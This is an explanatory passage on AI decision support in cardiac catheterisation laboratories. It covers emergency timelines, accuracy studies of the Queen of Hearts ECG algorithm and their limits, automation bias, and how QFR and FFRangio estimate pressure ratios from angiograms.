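# AI decision support in the cardiac catheterisation laboratory and the risks of its advice during time-critical procedures

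## What happens in the laboratory and where AI gives advice

A cardiac catheterisation laboratory is an X-ray room where cardiologists pass thin tubes, called catheters, from the wrist or groin into the arteries that feed the heart muscle. In angiography, they inject contrast, a liquid that shows up on X-ray, and film it as it runs through these arteries. If they find a narrow or blocked artery, they can open it from inside, usually with a balloon and then a stent, a small mesh tube that holds the artery open. This repair is called percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI). Cardiologists plan much of this work ahead, but primary PCI is an emergency treatment for STEMI, a heart attack with a raised ST segment on the electrocardiogram (ECG, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity). The usual cause is a blocked artery, which cardiologists must open at once because the muscle beyond the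 blockage is dying.

Software gives advice at several points. It reads the ECG, estimates from the X-ray film whether a narrowing limits blood flow, and measures the artery for a stent. Researchers are also testing language models that recommend treatment in sentences. All of this is called decision support, which means that software gives a clinician a measurement, classification, warning or recommendation, and the clinician decides. Wrong advice is more dangerous when nobody has time to check it, and the time available varies widely between decisions, even within a single emergency.

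### Who is in the room

An emergency team is small. *The Worcestershire Royal Hospital Primary Angioplasty Protocol*, from Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust in England, lists a daytime team of a consultant interventional cardiologist, a senior laboratory nurse, a second nurse, a cardiac physiologist and a radiographer. Out of hours, only one laboratory nurse is on call, and two nurses from the coronary care unit complete the team.

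The cardiologist works at the table, mostly watching the X-ray screen. The physiologist follows the heart rhythm and pressure trace, in many hospitals from a control room behind lead glass. The radiographer runs the X-ray equipment, one nurse assists or gives drugs, and another fetches what the team needs. In the United States, the *SCAI Expert Consensus Update on Best Practices in the Cardiac Catheterization Laboratory* (Naidu, Kolansky and colleagues, 2021) recommends that a nurse or equivalent stay with the patient throughout and watch breathing, oxygen, blood pressure and rhythm. It also recommends putting defibrillation pads on every STEMI patient before the procedure starts and holding drills for rare emergencies. Its volume standard for an operator is more than 50 PCIs a year, with 11 primary PCIs, so an operator at that minimum treats a STEMI about once a month.

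Attention is scarce in the catheterisation laboratory. Mohammad (2020), in *The interventionist mindset*, lists ten things the operator must keep in view, including the tip of the guide catheter, the far end of the wire (which can perforate the artery), the access site and the pressure trace. He warns that operators lose track of the patient's circulation just when a case becomes difficult, and that patients can die as a result. His article is opinion, without data, but another screen in the room does give the operator one more thing to watch.

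### From the first tracing to the open artery

When someone with chest pain calls an ambulance, the crew records an ECG and can send it ahead to the hospital. The US *Guideline for the Management of Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes*, by Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2025), allows ten minutes to record and interpret the ECG of a patient who reaches hospital with a suspected heart attack. It allows 90 minutes from first medical contact to the first device in the artery, or 120 if the journey to a PCI hospital is long. Each half hour of delay is associated with a 7.5% rise in the relative risk of death within a year, which corresponds to an increase from 10% to 10.75% for a patient whose risk was 10%.

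England measures the time to treatment from different starting points. *Quality statement 6* from NICE, which sets standards for the health service there, tracks how many patients receive primary PCI within 120 minutes of when they could have had clot-dissolving drugs, and how many receive it within 150 minutes of the call for help.

Someone must now decide whether to activate the catheterisation team, meaning call it in. Activation from the ambulance, before the patient arrives, is associated with lower mortality. A false activation, one that finds no blocked artery to treat, calls staff in unnecessarily and puts a patient through a catheterisation they did not need, while a missed activation leaves a blocked artery untreated. A first ECG that shows no STEMI does not rule one out. In a US registry that Rao and colleagues cite, 11% of patients who turned out to have a STEMI had a first ECG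 that did not show it, and 72.4% of those had a diagnostic ECG within the next 90 minutes. The remedy is to repeat the ECG, on the way to hospital if necessary.

By three o'clock the man is on the table. The cardiologist films his arteries to find the culprit lesion, the blockage that caused this heart attack, rather than narrowings he may have had for years. In a STEMI the culprit is often obvious because one artery stops abruptly on the film and the ECG has already pointed to that region of the heart. It is harder to find in heart attacks without ST elevation, where 40 to 70% of patients have narrowings in two or more arteries. Because the 90-minute limit still applies, the cardiologist has minutes at most to find it, then passes a wire and a balloon through the clot to restore blood flow.

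The stent comes next, and the pressure of time eases a little. The cardiologist can choose its size by eye from the film or by imaging the artery from inside with optical coherence tomography (OCT). A fine catheter shines infrared light on the artery wall as the operator draws it back, producing a series of detailed cross-sections. These show calcium, clot and torn plaque before stenting, and afterwards whether the stent has opened fully and lies against the wall. Blood blocks the light, so the team must flush the artery with contrast for each run, and OCT does not see deep into the wall. Rao and colleagues recommend imaging from inside the artery, by OCT or ultrasound, for complex narrowings and for the left main artery. They also report that a minimum stent area below 4.5 to 5.0 square millimetres on OCT, or about 2.4 to 2.5 millimetres across in a round vessel, predicts later problems.

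The technical name for "later trouble" is major adverse cardiac events (MACE), a combined count of outcomes that differ from trial to trial. The PRAMI trial of complete treatment in STEMI counted cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack and angina that drugs could not control. BIOVASC, which compared immediate with delayed treatment of further narrowings, counted death from any cause, heart attack, unplanned repeat treatment and stroke. MULTISTARS AMI, which made a similar comparison, also counted admission for heart failure. A fall in MACE may therefore mean fewer deaths, or the same number of deaths and fewer repeat procedures.

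The film of our patient also shows a narrowing in a second artery. Whether to stent that one too is where fractional flow reserve (FFR) comes in. FFR is the pressure beyond a narrowing divided by the pressure in the aorta, both taken at maximal flow, which the team usually brings about with a drug. Say the aortic pressure is 90 mmHg and the pressure beyond the narrowing is 68:

FFR = 68 / 90 = 0.76

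Pressure drops by about a quarter across the narrowing. A ratio of 0.80 or below usually favours treatment, so this narrowing would qualify. Had the second reading been 75, seven millimetres of mercury higher, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the cardiologist would usually have left the artery alone.

The standard way to measure FFR is to pass a wire with a pressure sensor across the narrowing. Angiography-derived FFR software, such as QFR and FFRangio, instead estimates the ratio from the X-ray images. Both methods help cardiologists decide whether to treat narrowings other than the culprit, a decision that can often wait. In the COMPLETE trial of 4,041 STEMI patients, those whose other narrowings were treated in a separate procedure up to 45 days later still had fewer cardiovascular deaths and heart attacks than those treated for the culprit alone. Later trials have shifted opinion towards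 treating all the narrowings in one procedure when the patient is stable and the narrowings are simple, but Rao and colleagues recommend this only weakly. They also cite a meta-analysis in which complete treatment brought the same benefit whether cardiologists used FFR or visual assessment to guide it.

The advice is the opposite for a patient in cardiogenic shock, whose heart is too weak to keep up the circulation. Cardiologists should open the culprit artery and routinely leave the others, because in the CULPRIT-SHOCK trial of 706 patients, death or dialysis was more common among those who had all their narrowed arteries treated at once. In such a patient, even an accurate FFR estimate could give no reason to treat the second artery.

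Blood pressure can fall at any point during the procedure. The heart muscle may be failing, the rhythm may have slowed, a wire may have perforated an artery so that blood collects around the heart, or the catheter tip may be jammed against the vessel wall, giving a false reading. Each cause needs a different response, and the team has seconds to a few minutes to tell them apart. If the cause is severe shock, the cardiologist may insert a microaxial flow pump, a small catheter-mounted pump that moves blood from the left ventricle into the aorta. Rao and colleagues consider this reasonable in selected STEMI patients based on one trial, but note higher rates of bleeding, inadequate blood flow to the limbs and kidney failure than with usual care.

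| Decision | Time available | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Activate the team | Minutes | ECG interpreted within 10 minutes of arrival; first device within 90 minutes of first contact |
| Identify the culprit lesion | Minutes | The same 90 minutes, much of it already gone |
| Size the stent | Minutes, often with flow already restored | Contrast dose, length of the procedure, the patient's condition |
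| Treat other narrowings or leave them | From the same procedure to about 45 days | The patient's stability; the schedules that trials have tested |
| Respond to falling blood pressure | Seconds to a few minutes | Loss of blood supply to the heart and brain |
| Insert a flow pump | Minutes | Depth of shock, weighed against bleeding and limb damage |

The figures for activation and for other narrowings come from the guideline and the trials it cites. The remaining entries are order-of-magnitude estimates. Vendors and reviewers use the term "real-time" support, which for FFR software refers to how fast the answer arrives. A cardiologist who doubts that answer can usually pass a pressure wire, ask a colleague in the morning or bring the patient back, but there is no time for this when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing.

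### What the software does

Some of this software is not AI as researchers now use the term. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Anand, Tagliafierro and colleagues, 2026), a review mostly about valve disease, reserves the term for systems that learn patterns from data. Traditional ECG programs follow rules that people wrote, such as printing a given diagnosis if a certain interval exceeds a set length and a certain wave is missing. These rules fail on unusual tracings. In the review's example, software labels an atypical right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, as a STEMI. Developers instead train a neural network on many thousands of tracings, from which it learns the distinguishing patterns.

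Both rule-based and neural-network ECG programs sort tracings into categories. Rule-based programs have been routine for decades, but Liang, Li and Ge (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in interventional cardiology*, rate the maturity of AI-read ECGs as "variable". Their examples are irregular rhythm, heart failure and valve disease, none of which is what an ambulance crew is trying to identify when it suspects a STEMI.

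Measuring tools are the most established AI tools inside the laboratory. *Part 2*, McAuliffe's (2026) survey of laboratory AI for practising cardiologists, describes FFRangio and QFR as commercially available. It also describes Ultreon, Abbott's software for OCT, which traces the edges of the vessel, finds calcium and maps where a stent does not touch the vessel wall. Companies can sell a product before anyone knows whether it helps patients. Liang and colleagues call QFR "relatively mature", with randomised trials supporting some tools of its type, but they call AI reading of OCT only "emerging", since most studies have assessed the images and few have followed the patients. They also caution that tools compute flow in different ways, so good results for one do not show that another works.

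Some measuring tools also give warnings. Ultreon, for example, flags a stent that has not expanded fully. Ordinary monitors give warnings without AI when pressure or oxygen crosses a limit that staff have set.

SmartAssist, the display and alarm system on Johnson & Johnson's Impella heart pumps, is doubtful as an example of AI under the definition that Anand and colleagues use. McAuliffe presents it as AI at work, but he describes a live display of circulation measurements with alarms, and neither needs software that has learned from data. The article he cites for the claim is about "future perspectives" of AI in Impella support. Until someone shows that SmartAssist has a learned component, it is better described as a display with alarms, and its record is better treated as evidence about alarms than about AI.

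Tools that recommend treatment in words are experimental. They use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and generate prose. Liang and colleagues think these tools could help with paperwork and looking up guidelines, but that nobody should treat their output as an autonomous recommendation in a high-stakes procedure. A physician must review it and be able to trace its sources, they argue. Some measurement software also recommends treatment. The same review describes software that measures calcium in the artery wall and, where deep calcium is more than 0.5 millimetres thick and covers more than 270 degrees of the artery's circumference, suggests breaking it up with shock waves or a rotating burr before stenting. A cardiologist who receives the measurement and the plan together may not check either of them.

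### Following wrong advice, rejecting right advice

Clinicians show automation bias when they follow automated advice even though other available evidence shows it to be wrong (an error of commission), or when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it (an error of omission).

Bittencourt's Portuguese editorial *Você Vai Avisá-los Quando Estiverem Errados?* (2025; roughly, "Will you tell them when they are wrong?") uses the ECG to illustrate errors of commission and omission. A doctor commits the first by reporting a finding that the software printed but the doctor cannot see in the tracing, assuming the software is right. Another doctor commits the second by no longer checking the ST segments properly unless the software marks them, and so misses a STEMI. Bittencourt uses a separate term, automation complacency, for the reduced vigilance behind the second error. In the catheterisation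 laboratory, an error of commission might be stenting a second artery because of a computed ratio of 0.77, when the images were poor and a pressure wire was available but unopened.

Under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting automated advice that is right. For example, a night doctor who has had three false STEMI alerts in a week may dismiss a fourth that is real. Anand and colleagues connect this kind of alert fatigue to older systems, which use fixed rules and account poorly for context. A hospital that teaches its staff to doubt the software may see less automation bias but more under-reliance.

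### The case for AI advice and the case against it

The case for AI advice begins with how people perform under pressure. A laboratory produces film, pressure traces, OCT frames and blood results together, and Liang and colleagues argue that operators combine them unevenly under time pressure, because doctors read the same images differently and often lack part of the information. One of their examples is OCT, whose frames arrive quickly but are slow to measure by hand, which limits what the operator can learn from them in an urgent case. Software measures every frame in the same way at any hour. McAuliffe goes further, arguing that algorithms use information the eye often cannot perceive and that imaging software already serves as a second opinion in the room. The gain should be largest where there is least expertise. Even Bittencourt, whose subject is over-reliance, thinks an ECG tool may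 be more useful in a remote emergency department with no cardiologist than in a large heart centre, and the same reasoning applies to a newly appointed operator on call at night with no senior colleague in the building.

The case against AI advice also starts from time pressure. An operator with seconds to act cannot check the advice, and wrong advice looks just like right advice on the screen. McAuliffe, though enthusiastic, grants that a text-generating tool can be fluent, confident and mistaken. Bittencourt doubts that greater accuracy would solve the problem. He argues that people come to trust a tool that is nearly always right, which makes its rare errors harder to catch. They also tend to trust systems they do not fully understand, and this bias grows as tasks become harder. He cites a 2004 study of automated ECG reading in which physicians failed to correct more than two thirds of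 the tracings that the software had wrongly labelled atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. In a third of the mislabelled cases, the patient received inappropriate treatment with rhythm drugs or blood thinners. The software was older and the label was not a STEMI alert, but the doctors had the tracing in front of them. Liang and colleagues, who favour careful adoption, also warn of technical faults, such as data that arrive late and devices that do not work together, and they want laboratories to have an emergency protocol for continuing without the system.

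## Accuracy studies of AI that reads the electrocardiogram and calls the team

Emergency staff decide whether to call the catheterisation team largely by measuring the ST segment, the stretch of an ECG between the main spike of a heartbeat and the rounded T wave after it. The usual criteria for STEMI require this segment to rise by at least 1 millimetre in two neighbouring leads, a lead being one of the twelve views of the heart on a standard ECG. In leads V2 and V3, at the front of the chest, the threshold is 1.5 millimetres for women, 2 for men of 40 or over and 2.5 for younger men. However, the height of the rise is a poor guide to whether an artery is blocked, which is what the cardiologist wants to know.

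### Why the ST criteria fail

An occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) is a heart attack caused by an acutely blocked artery, with or without ST elevation. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction by an Artificial Intelligence* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of three studies in which the ST criteria detected only 43% of OMIs. Some of the missed blockages affect the back of the heart, which the standard leads cover poorly. Others are recent, and an unusually tall T wave may be the only sign before the ST segment rises. Patients with missed blockages are often diagnosed with a heart attack without ST elevation and wait for an angiogram. *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of more than 60,000 patients with that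 diagnosis, 34% of whom had a blocked culprit artery.

The ST segment can also rise without a blocked artery in some healthy people, in people with a thickened left ventricle, after a cardiac arrest, and in takotsubo syndrome, a sudden weakening of the heart muscle that often follows severe stress. Left bundle branch block, a conduction fault, distorts the segment so much that the ordinary criteria do not apply. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Sharkey, Herman and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has prospectively validated any of the competing sets of STEMI criteria against angiograms or patient outcomes. AI therefore does not need to be very accurate to improve on them.

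### Training a network on angiograms

Developers train the network by supervised learning, which *Near future artificial intelligence in interventional cardiology*, by Bond, Rjoob and colleagues, explains for cardiologists. They label each ECG in their collection with the right answer, in this case whether the angiogram showed a blocked artery. The network turns a tracing into a number between 0 and 1. Training software compares that number with the label, adjusts the network's internal values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole collection many times. The network can use any feature of the tracing that tends to accompany a blocked artery, not only the ST segment.

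Queen of Hearts is an algorithm of this kind from Powerful Medical, a company in Bratislava. Its developers used 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with suspected heart attacks, according to the case report *PMcardio‐Assisted ECG Interpretation in Non‐ST‐Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome*. The review *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* reports that the network has about 210,000 adjustable values, of which some 60,000 extract features from the waveform and the rest combine those features into a score. A user can photograph a paper ECG, which the software converts back into a waveform. It has no information about the patient's pain, blood tests or history. The software reports an OMI if the score passes a threshold, which was 0.5 in the larger studies below.

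Because the angiogram supplies the label, it is also the reference standard against which researchers judge the algorithm. Cardiologists grade flow through the artery on the TIMI scale, from 0 (none) to 3 (normal). In the training data for Queen of Hearts, an acute culprit lesion counted as an OMI if flow was 0 to 2, or if flow was normal but the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, was very high. The second criterion allows for clots that dissolve by themselves, since an artery that is blocked when the crew records the ECG may be open by the time of the angiogram. The longer the wait, the less reliably the angiogram shows the state of the artery at the time of the ECG. Patients without ST elevation usually wait longest, so their labels are the least reliable, even though a better reading of the ECG would change the most for them. Bond and colleagues would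 ideally train on angiograms taken as promptly in these patients as in STEMI.

### The Queen of Hearts registry

*AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations*, by Herman, Mumma and colleagues, is the best-known test of the algorithm. The senior author presented it in October 2025 at TCT, a cardiology conference in San Francisco. The study used activation logs from January 2020 to May 2024 at three US hospitals, in Boston, Sacramento and Houston. Of 1,085 consecutive activations, 1,032 were eligible. The investigators ran Queen of Hearts on each patient's first ECG, blind to the outcome. They counted a STEMI as true only if the angiogram showed a culprit lesion and blood markers of heart damage were raised. By that standard, 601 activations (58.2%) were right and 431 were false.

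On the first ECG, the algorithm flagged 553 of the 601 true STEMIs, a sensitivity of 92.0%, while standard triage recognised 427, or 71.0%. Specificity, the share of patients without a STEMI whom a test correctly clears, was 81.0% for the algorithm and 29.0% for standard triage. The area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen true STEMI scores higher than a randomly chosen false activation, was 0.94. The investigators also reported false-positive rates of 7.9% for the algorithm and 41.8% for standard triage, and news headlines quoted these two figures.

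The published abstract gives the algorithm's 7.9% false-positive rate as 34 of 431 patients, but wrongly flagging only 34 of the 431 patients without a STEMI would mean a specificity of 92%, not the reported 81%. The abstract also gives the specificity as 431 of 531, and no group it describes has 531 patients. The percentages are consistent if the false-positive rates are shares of all 1,032 activations. For standard triage, 431 / 1,032 = 41.8%. An algorithm with 81% specificity wrongly flags 82 of the 431, and 82 / 1,032 = 7.9%. The published confidence intervals are also about as wide as expected for 1,032 patients. If this reading is right, the algorithm would have flagged about one in five of the patients without a STEMI, rather than the one in thirteen that "34 of 431" implies.

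Lead author Herman is a co-founder and the chief medical officer of Powerful Medical, according to the disclosures in Sharkey and colleagues' paper. The American College of Cardiology's press release, *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025), described him only as a cardiovascular researcher at a Belgian hospital. Two more authors, Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, are consultants to the company and hold stock options. In the company's summary, *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations* (2025), another five authors share an affiliation mark with Herman that probably denotes the company, which would mean that eight of the 19 authors have ties to it. Aggarwal (2025) reported from the conference, in *AI-Powered ECG Interpretation Found Better than Standard ECG in Acute MI*, that the company also supported the registry.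 Because people with a stake in the product helped to design and report its test, replication by others matters more than usual. These ties do not make the figures wrong, however, and the blinding is a real protection.

### What the registry cannot show

The registry includes only the 1,032 patients for whom clinicians had already called the team. It omits people with a suspicious ECG whom a doctor rightly kept out of the laboratory, so it cannot be used to calculate how often clinicians correctly decide not to call. It also omits people whose blockage everyone missed, so neither the 71% nor the 92% is a detection rate for blocked arteries in general. Cooper and colleagues, who published the Houston hospital's experience separately, accept that a cohort of activations alone cannot support a valid comparison of sensitivity between the algorithm and routine care. All 601 patients with a true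 STEMI eventually triggered an activation, so the possible gain for the 126 extra patients whom the algorithm flagged on the first ECG was an earlier alarm, perhaps by a few minutes and perhaps by much more.

Nobody acted on the output either, so the review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* calls the gains "modeled rather than observed". Powerful Medical writes in its summary that false activations "declined from 42% to 8%", although no hospital cancelled an activation on the algorithm's advice. The 48 true STEMIs that the algorithm missed matter most for safety. Clinicians called the team for all 48, but only experiments that give clinicians wrong readings, or use in practice, can show whether they would have done so with a negative result on the screen.

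Mohamad Alkhouli, a Mayo Clinic cardiologist who wrote the accompanying editorial, also cautioned that the developers built the model to detect occluded arteries rather than STEMI. He wanted prospective validation in diverse populations before anyone relied on it.

### Other validations, and the first from 2026

The registry already covers the hospital and years (2022 and 2023) in Cooper and colleagues' study, so the study is not an independent replication, but it does show where the errors occur. Of 304 activations, 118 were false. The algorithm correctly cleared 86 of these and failed to flag 20 of the 186 true blockages. It cleared 15 of 17 patients whose false alarm came from a thickened left ventricle, but only 9 of 16 whose ECG had changed after a cardiac arrest. It also cleared all seven false alarms in patients with left bundle branch block, but this is less impressive because the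 algorithm is not good at finding blockages in such patients.

Sharkey and colleagues ran the Queen of Hearts algorithm on 2,523 activations of the catheterisation team at three centres in the US Midwest, none of which had contributed to its development. It flagged 93.8% of the 2,076 heart attacks with a culprit lesion, but only 20 of the 35 in patients with left bundle branch block. The algorithm may return a negative answer too often when this conduction fault is present. A cardiologist reread the ECGs from all 128 heart attacks with a culprit lesion that the algorithm had missed and found a pattern that warranted activation in 81 of them, so a doctor who still read the tracings could have caught those errors.

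The study's specificity of 79.7% was calculated from only 133 patients, who had neither a culprit lesion nor a rise in troponin. Sharkey and colleagues excluded from that calculation another 314 patients who had raised troponin but no culprit lesion. The algorithm flagged 193 of these, including 78% of those with takotsubo syndrome. Herman and colleagues' definition would count them as false activations, which would lower specificity to 51% (227 of 447). It is debatable which definition is fairer. *Impact of a Cloud-Based Care Coordination Platform on False Cardiac Catheterization Laboratory Activations* did not count such cases as false, because doctors typically cannot tell these patients from those with true STEMIs when they have to decide. By that definition, the false activation rate at the researchers' own hospital was about 10%.

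Lindow and colleagues come closest to removing the selection problem. They applied the Queen of Hearts algorithm to 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain in 2017 and 2018, whether or not anyone suspected a blockage. Of these, 467 (1.9%) had an OMI. The algorithm detected 243 of the OMIs (52%) and raised 237 false alarms, while the ST criteria detected 107 (23%) and raised 504 false alarms. This comparison is better evidence for the algorithm than anything in the US registry. Among its false alarms, 133 patients were having another kind of heart attack.

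One caution is that the study compared the algorithm with software measurements of the ST segments, and no doctor read the tracings. Another is that three of its authors, Herman, Smith and Meyers, own shares in Powerful Medical, although the study began at a university and the company did not judge the diagnoses.

The review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* describes ROMIAE, a multicentre study that enrolled patients as they arrived and tested a different network. The network achieved an area under the curve of 0.878 for heart attacks of all kinds. But the emergency physicians were blinded to the AI result, as Crawford notes, so this study too measured accuracy and not the effect of advice. Cooper and colleagues cite two prospective implementations of Queen of Hearts in which false activations and time to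 treatment both fell. Randomised trials, including ARISE, have begun to test what happens when clinicians can act on the AI result.

### The same accuracy in two groups of 1,000 patients

Suppose that Queen of Hearts has the sensitivity and specificity found in the US registry, 92% and 81%, and that a hospital calls the team for every alarm. Among 1,000 patients with chest pain for whom clinicians already want to activate the team, 58% have a blocked artery. The algorithm would flag 534 of those 580 patients and 80 of the 420 without a blockage, so about 87% of its alarms would be correct.

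If 2% of 1,000 people who walk into an emergency department with chest pain have a blocked artery, the algorithm would flag 18 of those 20. It would also flag 19% of the 980 people without a blockage, or 186 people. The team would come in 204 times, 186 of them for patients with no blocked artery to open.

| Per 1,000 patients with chest pain | Registry accuracy, 58% blocked | Registry accuracy, 2% blocked | Lindow and colleagues' results, 1.9% blocked |
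|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked arteries | 580 | 20 | 19 |
| Correct alarms | 534 | 18 | 10 |
| Missed blockages | 46 | 2 | 9 |
| False alarms | 80 | 186 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 13% | 91% | 49% |

The last column shows that the algorithm had higher specificity and lower sensitivity in Sweden than in the middle column. Both measures depend on which patients are tested. Most people with chest pain have an ECG that is easy to clear, so specificity in Sweden was 99%. However, ambulance crews had already taken patients with obvious STEMIs straight to the laboratory or the coronary care unit. The remaining blockages were subtle, and the algorithm missed nearly half of them. A separate study of high-risk patients without ST elevation, cited in the PMcardio case report, found a similar sensitivity of 58% on the first ECG, with better results when staff repeated it. A hospital that installs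 the software at the front door will not get the 92% reported in the press release, and a doctor there who treats a negative result as the all-clear will sometimes make a serious mistake.

### Weighing a missed blockage against a false activation

A missed blockage mostly delays treatment. In the Swedish study, patients whose OMI the algorithm later flagged had waited a median of 2.8 hours from ECG to angiogram, and those whose OMI it did not flag had waited 19 hours. Only 21 of the flagged patients had an angiogram within 90 minutes, so earlier alarms could have helped many of the others. Hellerman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model*, note that patients with a totally blocked artery but no ST elevation have a higher risk of death and MACE. It is harder to establish how much of that risk comes from the delay. The American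 College of Cardiology's press release links treatment after 90 minutes with a threefold rise in mortality, far more than the 7.5% per half hour in the US guideline. Patients in shock or just resuscitated take longer to treat and are more likely to die anyway, so delay cannot account for all of the threefold rise.

A false activation exposes the patient to an arterial puncture, contrast and radiation, and may delay the right treatment. Among Sharkey and colleagues' patients without a culprit lesion, ten had sepsis, two had a clot in the lungs and one had a torn aorta. A false activation also occupies the team, so where only one laboratory nurse is on call at night, a second patient with a real STEMI may have to wait. CRTonline reported that Herman and colleagues put the usual rate of false activation at 15 to 30% and listed staff fatigue among its harms. An activation labelled false is not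 always wasted, though. In Houston, 31 of the 118 patients with a "false" activation went on to have a stent, a balloon or bypass surgery, because they had serious coronary disease even if it had not caused an acute blockage.

*Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, a small study of 33 difficult ECGs, argues that a missed blockage should count for more than a false alarm, because the patient may lose heart muscle while a false alarm mainly wastes resources. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle how many false alarms are acceptable to find one more blockage. Lindow and colleagues' results at different thresholds allow a rough answer. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would have found 57 more blockages but caused 581 more false alarms, about ten for each extra blockage found. Raising it to 0.95 would have avoided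 177 false alarms but missed 85 more blockages, about two false alarms avoided for each extra blockage missed.

Missing a blocked artery to avoid two false alarms seems a poor choice in almost any hospital. Whether ten false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. If a cardiologist rereads the tracing and the nurse repeats the ECG, ten false alarms take perhaps an hour of work in total. If each one brings the night team in from home, the same threshold would exhaust the staff within weeks, and they would start to ignore the alarms.

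## Accuracy studies of AI that measures arteries and recommends treatment

An angiogram soon shows whether software has read an ECG correctly, but usually nobody finds out whether the numbers software calculates during a procedure, such as a pressure ratio or a stent diameter, were correct. A cardiologist who accepts a computed pressure ratio of 0.77 does not then check it with a pressure wire, because the software is used to avoid the wire. Accuracy studies, in which researchers obtained both the computed and the measured values, are therefore the main guide to how often the software is wrong. Most patients in these studies were stable, or had urgent disease but normal flow through the artery, and some of the best-known studies tested software with little AI in it.

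### From an X-ray film to a pressure ratio

Quantitative flow ratio (QFR) estimates FFR from ordinary angiograms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared QFR version 3.0 in April 2025 and published with the clearance a manufacturer's summary that describes each step (FDA, 2025).

The software needs two films of the same artery, taken from directions at least 25 degrees apart. A neural network labels each film as showing the right coronary artery, the left anterior descending (which runs down the front of the heart) or the circumflex (which curls round its side). The user chooses the stretch to analyse. The software then picks a frame from each film that was taken at end-diastole, just before the heart contracts, and has enough contrast in the artery to show its outline. It finds end-diastole from the ECG if there is one, and otherwise uses a second neural network.

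Another network separates the artery from the background, so the software can match points such as branches between the two views and correct for breathing and heart movement. The software proposes where the segment starts and ends, and traces its edges. It then builds a three-dimensional model from the two outlines and estimates how wide each part of the artery would be without the narrowing.

To estimate flow, the software counts how many frames the contrast takes to travel along the artery. At 15 frames a second, for instance, contrast that takes 12 frames to cover 60 millimetres is moving at 75 millimetres a second. Multiplying the speed by the artery's cross-section gives the volume of blood per second. The Japanese *Consensus document on the clinical application of invasive functional coronary angiography* explains that QFR then adds up the pressure lost over successive 6-millimetre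 lengths, allowing for friction and for flow separating from the wall beyond a narrowing, and calculates the ratio from the total loss.

The neural networks locate the artery, and conventional formulas turn its shape into a ratio. Version 3.0 also counts the frames without AI. This division matters for safety because a cardiologist can see at once that the software has labelled the wrong artery, but a wrong assumption about flow does not show on the screen.

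Small errors in the outline can also change the advice. In a smooth tube with steady flow, the pressure lost to friction is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the diameter. In the earlier example, the pressure was 90 mmHg before the narrowing and 68 beyond it, a ratio of 0.76. If the software traces the narrowing 10% too wide, say 1.65 millimetres instead of 1.5, the computed loss falls from 22 mmHg to 22 / 1.1⁴, or 15. The ratio becomes 75 / 90 = 0.83, and the advice changes from treating the artery to leaving it alone. QFR uses a more elaborate model, so this is only a rough guide to the effect of a 0.15-millimetre error.

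### How often someone must correct the software

The manufacturer, QFR Solutions, tested the automated steps separately.

| Step | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the artery | Neural network | Correct for 96% of right coronary, 88% of left anterior descending and 78% of circumflex studies |
| Choose the frame | ECG rule, or neural network without an ECG | 83% correct with the ECG rule, 81% with the network |
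| Find the segment's start and end | Neural network | 77% correct, 11% slightly off, 8% wrong, 4% no result |
| Measure flow | Conventional image processing | Met a limit stricter than the repeatability of wire FFR; no figure published |
| Compute the ratio | Formulas for pressure loss | No accuracy figure published |

The company had set a pass mark of 80% for the first three steps, reasoning that they assist a user rather than replace one. Artery naming passed when averaged across the three arteries, although the circumflex alone would have failed. For the start and end points, the company counted small deviations as acceptable, which gives 88%, and allowed no more than 10% to be completely wrong. The 8% that were completely wrong met that limit, but adding the 4% with no result would have exceeded it. The summary also omits the number of patients and films in each test.

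One analysis needs all three steps to succeed. For the left anterior descending artery without an ECG, the figures are 0.88 for the name, 0.88 for the start and end points and 0.81 for the frame:

0.88 × 0.88 × 0.81 ≈ 0.63

If the errors are independent, about 37% of analyses need at least one human correction. The same calculation gives 44% for the circumflex and 32% for the right coronary artery.

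The assumption that errors at different steps are independent is probably wrong, since a blurred film is likely to cause trouble at several steps. About 19% of analyses of the left anterior descending artery would need correction if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and about 43% if they never overlapped. Both figures assume that the averages for frames and end points hold for this artery.

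Those rates show how often the software needs correction, not how often its final answer is wrong. The user must verify the frame and confirm the start and end points, and can correct every automated step before the software calculates the ratio. In the previous version, the user had to do these steps by hand, so even software that needs correction a third of the time saves work. The FDA defines this class of software as a tool that "cannot be used alone for clinical decision making". The safety of QFR 3.0 therefore depends on the user checking each proposal carefully, which is harder to keep doing when most proposals are right.

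Finding someone to do the checking is difficult in an emergency, because QFR runs in a web browser in the control room while the operator stands at the table in sterile clothing. Either the operator steps away or a colleague does it, and at night there may be no colleague with the training.

### What FAST-FFR found

FFRangio calculates the same ratio differently, as Kobayashi, Collet and colleagues describe in *Diagnostic performance of angiography-based fractional flow reserve by patient and lesion characteristics*. An operator enters the patient's aortic pressure, selects three views and marks the artery and its branches. The software builds a model of the arterial tree and treats each segment as a resistor in an electrical circuit, with a resistance that depends on the segment's length and width. It estimates normal maximal flow from the total volume and length of the arteries. The ratio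 is the maximal flow with the narrowing divided by the maximal flow without it.

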